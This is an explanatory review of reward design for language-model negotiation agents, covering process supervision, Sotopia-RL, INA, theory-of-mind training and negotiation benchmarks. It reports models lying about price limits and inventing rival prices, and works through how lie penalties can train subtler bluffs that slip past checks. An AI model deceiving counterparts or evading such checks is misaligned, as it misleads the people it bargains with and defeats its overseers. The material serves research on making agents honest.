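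Applying the same reward to bargaining would create another problem, because it would teach the buyer to disclose its limit, as the untrained cologne buyer did. In the table of messages, revealing the $100 limit scores better than keeping quiet because it brings the seller's beliefs closer to the truth. House showings avoid this problem because the facts at issue concern the house. For bargaining, a researcher would probably want to penalise only messages that move the seller's beliefs away from the truth, so that the buyer could keep quiet without being penalised.

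### Is bluffing about a limit part of the game?

Someone could defend the cologne buyer by saying that experienced negotiators don't take "that's my best offer" literally. Each side knows the other has a reason to exaggerate and can test the claim by holding out. On this view, bluffing about one's limit is more like bluffing in poker than lying, and both sides in the cologne sale were doing it.

The defence has some merit where both sides really do discount such claims, but even then the convention can prevent worthwhile sales. Suppose a buyer truthfully gives $70 as their limit but can't prove it. The seller, whose cost is $60, assumes that the buyer is bluffing and insists on $80. They lose a sale that would have been worth $10 between them.

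The defence is much harder to extend to invented facts. People discount a claim about a limit because only the speaker knows the limit and everyone knows why the speaker might misstate it. A price at another shop is public information, and a seller who hears it may take it as fact. In these experiments the seller can't phone the shop to check.

A convention that let buyers invent prices would also make true ones useless. Suppose one buyer in five can get the item elsewhere for $65. If only those buyers say so, the seller can rely on the claim and match the price. If every buyer says so, the seller learns nothing, because the chance that the claim is true is still one in five. Buyers with a real alternative then lose its benefit unless they can prove they have one.

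The defence also fails when the counterpart doesn't know the convention. The cologne seller exaggerated its own minimum price, yet its private reasoning accepted that the buyer had "capped their offer at $30". So the fact that both sides bluffed is poor evidence that each recognised the other's bluffs.

People may be in a similar position with a model. Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to realise otherwise, so they could not have adjusted to a machine's conventions. People who know they are bargaining with a model may still expect it to be truthful, because they have used similar models as assistants.

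A marketplace could supply some of the missing knowledge by announcing that agents' statements about their own limits are not promises, but that any price they quote from elsewhere must be real. Two companies that trade through agents every day would soon learn not to take "final offer" as a promise. But a person who buys a used car once in ten years and doesn't read the announcement would be about as easy to mislead as the naive listener in the house showings.

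## Rewarding the steps of a negotiation

A marketplace rule that quoted prices must be real has little effect unless someone checks the quotes. In training, process supervision can do this checking by grading or correcting what a model says and thinks as it negotiates.

Rewarding the steps of a negotiation takes four main forms. A *hard rule* is a condition that a program can check, such as Liu and colleagues' ban on offers above the buyer's budget. A *turn score* rates each message. A *judge of conduct* assesses how a party behaved, and may give one verdict on the whole conversation. *Worked reasoning* gives the model examples of good thinking to copy.

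| Form | What sets the standard | A problem it can catch | A problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | A condition written in advance | An offer above the buyer's budget | An invented price at another shop |
| Turn score | A rating of each message | A rude reply that nearly ends the talks | A concession that proves costly three turns later |
| Judge of conduct | A reading of the conversation | A buyer who calls three different prices final | A lie about something the judge has no record of |
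| Worked reasoning | Examples, often from a stronger model | A buyer who never considers what the seller wants | A bad habit that the stronger model shares |

Chen and colleagues take a different approach, dividing the final reward more finely among the turns. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) warns that a reward at the end can give too much credit to the last step, which in a negotiation may be just "I accept". A finer division can correct that, but it still gives credit to a lie that helped earn the reward.

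### An idea from mathematics

Much of the early research on process supervision concerned mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on the steps and found similar rates of wrong answers. Its rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and step feedback otherwise. A sale price reliably measures what the buyer gained, but it is a complete measure only if it doesn't matter how the buyer got that price.

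In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People checked each step of many solutions, and the researchers trained a second model on those labels to judge new solutions. This model did better than one trained on final answers, even when only the final answer counted. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues thought Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage because they had used less step-by-step supervision.

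More recent work applies the idea to models that act over several turns. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search Wikipedia and then answer a question. When they used GRPO and rewarded only the final answer, the model stopped making successful searches and got no answers right. When they also rewarded good searches, but gave all the rewards at the end, it got 33% right. Giving the same kinds of rewards at the turn that earned them raised this to 50%.

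The gain was much smaller with PPO, the method that uses a critic. Average accuracy across seven sets of questions was 43.2% with a final reward alone and 44.7% when another language model also scored each turn. So turn scores can help a great deal when training would otherwise collapse, but only a little when training already works.

The GRPO version would also be impractical for most bargaining, for two reasons that don't apply to PPO. It samples a new group of replies at every turn but the last, so with eight replies per group, a six-turn negotiation would need 8⁵, or 32,768, dialogues for a single item. It also requires every dialogue in a group to have the same number of turns, but a negotiation ends whenever someone accepts or leaves.

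### Why a bargaining move has no answer key

A step in a calculation is right or wrong whatever comes next, but whether an offer is a good move depends on the seller. Opening at $65 is good if the seller will lower the price and bad if the seller will leave. The buyer cannot see which kind of seller it faces, and a person grading the transcript may not know either.

Researchers can label the steps of a math solution without asking people. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, they have a model finish a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. They consider a step reliable if it usually leads to the correct answer.

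The same procedure could be applied to a negotiation. But like a critic, it would rate an invented rival price above a plain offer whenever the lie led to better terms. Unlike a false step in a proof, which usually spoils the answer, a false step in a negotiation may improve the price. *Sotopia-RL* draws the same contrast and gives the example of a misleading claim that helps a negotiator get a better result.

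### The case for grading steps, and the case against

The argument for process supervision has five steps.

1. A reward based on the settlement gives the same score to any two negotiations with the same settlement.
2. An honest negotiation and a dishonest one can end in the same settlement.
3. Such a reward therefore cannot favour honesty for its own sake, and it favours lying wherever lies bring better terms.
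4. A grader that reads the talk can tell honest from dishonest negotiations often enough to change which of them training favours.
5. A model trained on the grader's verdicts becomes more honest, and doesn't merely learn to get past the grader.

The first three are hard to dispute. A buyer could reach $70 by truthfully pointing out a scratch or by inventing a rival price, and the record of the sale would be the same. The other two are empirical claims. Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment with house showings supports the fourth, since rewarding accurate beliefs in the listener greatly reduced deception by that measure. It gives less support to the fifth, because the researchers tested the model with the same measure they had used to train it.

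The argument against scoring each turn is that someone must decide which turns are good. Whether a turn is good depends on the counterpart's hidden limit and on future replies, so the score will reflect the designer's own theory of how to bargain. Training then pushes the model to follow that theory, even where it is wrong. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided turn scores for this reason.

This objection is strongest against grading tactics. Detecting a lie doesn't require a theory of bargaining. If a buyer with a $100 limit says it can't pay more than $70, the program can check that claim against the limit it has on file. A designer could therefore accept both arguments, grade only truthfulness, and leave opening offers and concessions to the final reward. The designer would still have to decide whether to tolerate bluffs about limits, but that is a choice about acceptable conduct, which the designer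 has to make anyway.

Most of the experiments so far grade something other than truthfulness, so they test the case against more directly than the case for.

### Rules that let a bad deal through

Bergemann and colleagues included a consistency check in their reward that penalises accepting or offering terms worse than those already refused, which is a reasonable rule but misses the main problem.

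Suppose a seller with a cost of $60 asks for $80 and then $70, while the buyer offers $40, $50 and $55. The seller accepts $55 and loses $5. It has refused only lower offers, and its asking prices have only come down, so it passes both parts of the check and earns the full half point. It would have earned the same half point if it had refused the $55 and left.

The rule can also penalise good judgment. If a seller refuses $68 early on and then learns that the buyer is about to leave, taking $65 might be sensible, but the rule treats it as a mistake.

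Ahmad, Saurabh and colleagues (2023), in *INA*, used a more elaborate reward that combined four parts. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small early language model, to sell electronics in bundles, such as a tablet with a stylus and a memory card. The customer could haggle over the price or ask to drop an item.

| Part | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Intent consistency | A message that matches the move the model meant to make, according to a classifier |
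| Price gap | A final price close to the seller's first price |
| Negotiation strategy | Accepting offers at or above the seller's minimum, and refusing lower ones |
| Interactiveness | Wording that differs from earlier messages of the same kind |

The published formula for the strategy part doesn't separate good refusals from bad acceptances, though it should. It multiplies +1 for accepting or −1 for refusing by a number that depends on the customer's offer. That number is 0 for any offer below the minimum, so with a $60 minimum, accepting $55 and refusing it both score 0. At exactly $60, accepting scores +1 and refusing scores −1. The formula therefore gives the seller a strong incentive to accept an offer at its minimum, but no incentive either way just below it. The code may differ from the printed formula, since the paper describes the reward as encouraging refusals below the minimum.

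The other parts have flaws too. The classifier behind the intent score was right only 71.2% of the time. A seller's interactiveness score drops when it repeats "I can't go below $60" in the same words, even if the statement is true and the customer keeps asking. A seller that invented a new excuse each time would score higher.

Three evaluators each held 15 conversations with the system and rated them. The full reward got the best ratings, including 2.4 for consistency, compared with 1.8 without the intent score. Its rating for a fair outcome was 1.8, which fell to 1.6 without the strategy part and 1.4 without the price part. Oddly, fairness fell most when the researchers removed a reward for keeping the price high. The ratings are also hard to interpret because the stated scale runs from 1 to 3, yet one of the comparison systems received a 0 and a 0.5.

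### Turns that look better than the deal

Cosentino and colleagues tested whether turns that look more strategic lead to better agreements. They simulated a car sale with and without a template that required both agents, before each offer, to name something they would give up, something they wanted in return, and the exchange they proposed. In half of the conditions, each agent also saw a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

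| Condition | Distance from an efficient contract | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| No list, no template | 0.084 | 5% |
| No list, template | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both have lists, no template | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both have lists, template | 0.058 | 20% |

Lower distances are better, so the template didn't help in either case. Among agents with lists, failures rose from 13% to 20%, although with 100 negotiations per condition that difference could be chance.

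One transcript suggests why. The buyer proposed a sensible exchange and the seller replied with another, but the two did not fit together. A good trade depends on the other side's reply, which a score for a single turn cannot include. The experiment shows that a score for stating a trade could have gone up while the agreements stayed the same. It does not show what training on a turn score would teach, because these agents were given instructions but no training.

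Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they broke each search task into separate turns and trained a model on them one at a time. The model often scored well on the turns but badly on the answers. Its average accuracy with turn scores was 29.3% when they trained it this way, compared with 44.7% when they trained it on the whole task.

*Sotopia-RL* also trains on single turns, but with much better results. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each message contributed to the speaker's goal, from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each rating by the score for the goal itself. A second model then learns to predict these ratings from the conversation up to that point, and its predictions become the reward.

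The improvement depended on rating messages in hindsight. The full version reached a goal score of 7.81 out of 10 on hard social situations. When GPT-4o rated each message without seeing what came next, the trained model scored 6.69, no better than the 6.76 from imitation alone. This fits the argument that a grader can see little of a bargaining turn's value at the time.

But scoring turns in hindsight also makes each turn's score depend on the negotiation's result. A false claim that contributes 0.9 to a negotiation that scores 9 receives 8.1 before rescaling, while an honest refusal that makes the same contribution to one that scores 2 receives 1.8. *Sotopia-RL* would therefore credit an effective lie more precisely than a single final score does, and its calculation includes no penalty for lying.

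The full version averages the goal rating with ratings for maintaining the relationship and seeking information. Human evaluations show which of these three ratings helped.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal rating | People's goal rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, the earlier imitation method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Turn scores for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Turn scores for goal, relationship and information | 7.81 | 5.89 |

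Switching to turn-by-turn scores for the goal added 0.37 according to GPT-4o and 0.39 according to people, so that gain looks real. Including the other two ratings in the reward added another 0.60 according to GPT-4o but only 0.09 according to people. The researchers argue that the model wasn't reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in its reward, because the improvement held with five different judge models and five different partners. But the judges could share a bias that people don't. A reward for maintaining the relationship might teach friendliness that language models rate more highly than people do, though nobody tested for that.

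### Teaching a model to anticipate the other side

A researcher can teach a model how to think before acting instead of scoring what it does. Hua and colleagues tried this with *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else wants and will do. For each move in their format, the model infers the other party's preferences, chooses an action, and predicts the response.

Telling the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to use this format lowered its average score over four games from 0.454 to 0.353. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 play with the same format and trained the small model to imitate it, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another copy on the actions without this reasoning.

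| Game | Untrained | Told to use the format | Imitated actions only | Imitated actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

The reasoning helped in every game, but more than half of the average gain came from Craigslist. It also helped when a single model learned all four games together, raising the average from 0.495 to 0.525.

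The untrained model was already fairly good at inferring preferences (about 62% accuracy), but it predicted the counterpart's next action only about 54% of the time. Training raised accuracy on next actions by roughly 30 percentage points and accuracy on preferences by much less. Across the trained models, those that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while skill at inferring preferences made little difference. This is a correlation over a limited set of models, but it makes sense. To choose an offer, a buyer needs to predict whether the seller will accept $70 or leave, and knowing that the seller wants more money barely helps with that.

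The experiment doesn't show whether theory of mind itself caused the gain. The comparison model copied actions without the extra reasoning, so any useful reasoning before each move might have produced part of the gain. A fairer comparison would include a third copy trained on reasoning of the same length that never mentions the counterpart's likely response.

Outcome-only training still did somewhat better. The models that Hua and colleagues trained with rewards averaged about 0.58 on the same four games, although the Craigslist model had first been trained to imitate examples. The two methods could be combined. Training on worked reasoning could teach the model moves it would rarely try by itself, and training with the outcome reward could then reinforce the ones that score well.

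Neither method makes a model more honest. Predicting the seller's response is as useful for choosing a lie as for choosing a fair offer. Imitation can also pass on dishonest habits. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer, for example, learned this way to cite market prices it had no information about.

### How large must a penalty for bluffing be?

A mixed design could keep the own-surplus reward and subtract a penalty when a check finds a false statement. Suppose an honest buyer gets an average of 0.35 of the bargaining range, counting failed talks as 0, and bluffing raises this to 0.45. The check catches a quarter of bluffs. With a penalty *P*, a bluffing buyer earns

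0.45 − 0.25*P*

on average. That is less than 0.35 only if *P* is greater than 0.4. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain from bluffing divided by the chance of getting caught. Here it must be larger than the honest buyer's entire average reward, even though the bluff gains only 0.10.

The penalty must be larger still if the check mistakenly penalizes some honest buyers. If the check flags a fraction *q* of bluffing negotiations and a fraction *f* of honest ones, the penalty must exceed 0.10 ÷ (*q* − *f*).

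| Bluffs caught | Honest negotiations flagged | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.00 |

If the check flags honest and dishonest negotiations equally often, no penalty is large enough.

An average catch rate can also hide bluffs that the check rarely catches. Suppose half of the buyer's bluffs are crude claims that the check catches 45% of the time, and half are subtle ones that it catches 5% of the time. The average is still 25%, so a penalty of 0.5 looks sufficient. But with that penalty, a crude bluff earns 0.225, an honest negotiation 0.35 and a subtle bluff 0.425. Training would remove the crude bluffs and favour the subtle ones, and the catch rate would fall towards 5%. Deterring the subtle bluffs would take a penalty above 2. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered manipulative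 conversations out of a chatbot's training data, the chatbot sometimes became manipulative in subtler ways.

A very large penalty can lead GRPO to reinforce bad deals, because GRPO scores each dialogue relative to the others in its group. Suppose seven dialogues earn 0.30, 0.35 and so on up to 0.60, and an eighth, which the check flags, earns 0.45 before any penalty. Without a penalty, the worst deal gets an advantage of −1.60 and the best gets +1.60. With a penalty of 2, the flagged dialogue gets −2.62 and the other seven get advantages from +0.15 to +0.60, so the update reinforces even the worst deal, along with any bluff the check missed.

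Catching more bluffs is therefore better than punishing a few severely. Claims about the buyer's own limit are the easiest to check. To catch invented facts, the researcher could give the buyer a list of real prices from other shops and flag any quoted price that isn't on it.

### Tests that look past the deal rate

Better tests can show whether a training method worked, even if they aren't part of the reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, describe negotiation as only partly verifiable, because a program can check the agreement but not the reasoning and talk that led to it. In their TERMS-Bench, the agent bargains with a simulator whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance are known to the researchers but hidden from the agent. This helps the researchers explain why the agent got a bad price.

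In one study, 13 language models each took part in 1,800 negotiations. They faced six types of counterpart, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the agent's offers and in whether their messages gave reliable clues. One type was deliberately erratic and another applied pressure. The researchers recorded deals, surplus, the agent's stated beliefs about the counterpart and the number of broken rules. The leading models nearly always closed feasible deals, but they differed in how much they gained, how well they read the clues and how accurate their beliefs were.

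The test can also separate poor inference from poor use of information. The agent first negotiates normally. It then repeats the task with the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, and again with the traits themselves. Suppose its average gains are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.50, while the best policy the researchers can calculate for that simulator gets 0.65. Better inference would add 0.06, and removing the remaining uncertainty would add another 0.04. The agent still falls 0.15 short when it knows the counterpart's traits, so it needs practice in making offers more than help in inferring those traits.

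Hua and colleagues adapted the Calendar and Marketplace games from Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench. Both games score how good the result is for the user, as well as whether the agent completed the task. Hua and colleagues also ran several OpenAI models on their versions, where a score of 1 is the best possible result for the user.

| Model | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 0.804 |
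| GPT-5.1 | 0.573 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.643 | 0.727 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.702 | 0.985 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4.1 on both games. GPT-5.5 did best on both, and its Marketplace score means it captured nearly the whole bargaining range for the buyer. That is excellent for the user but close to the worst possible result for the seller, so the score doesn't measure how fair the split is.

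The six main measures in TERMS-Bench don't count false statements by the agent either. A basic count would not be difficult to add, because the program assigns the agent's price limit and could compare it with what the agent tells the counterpart.
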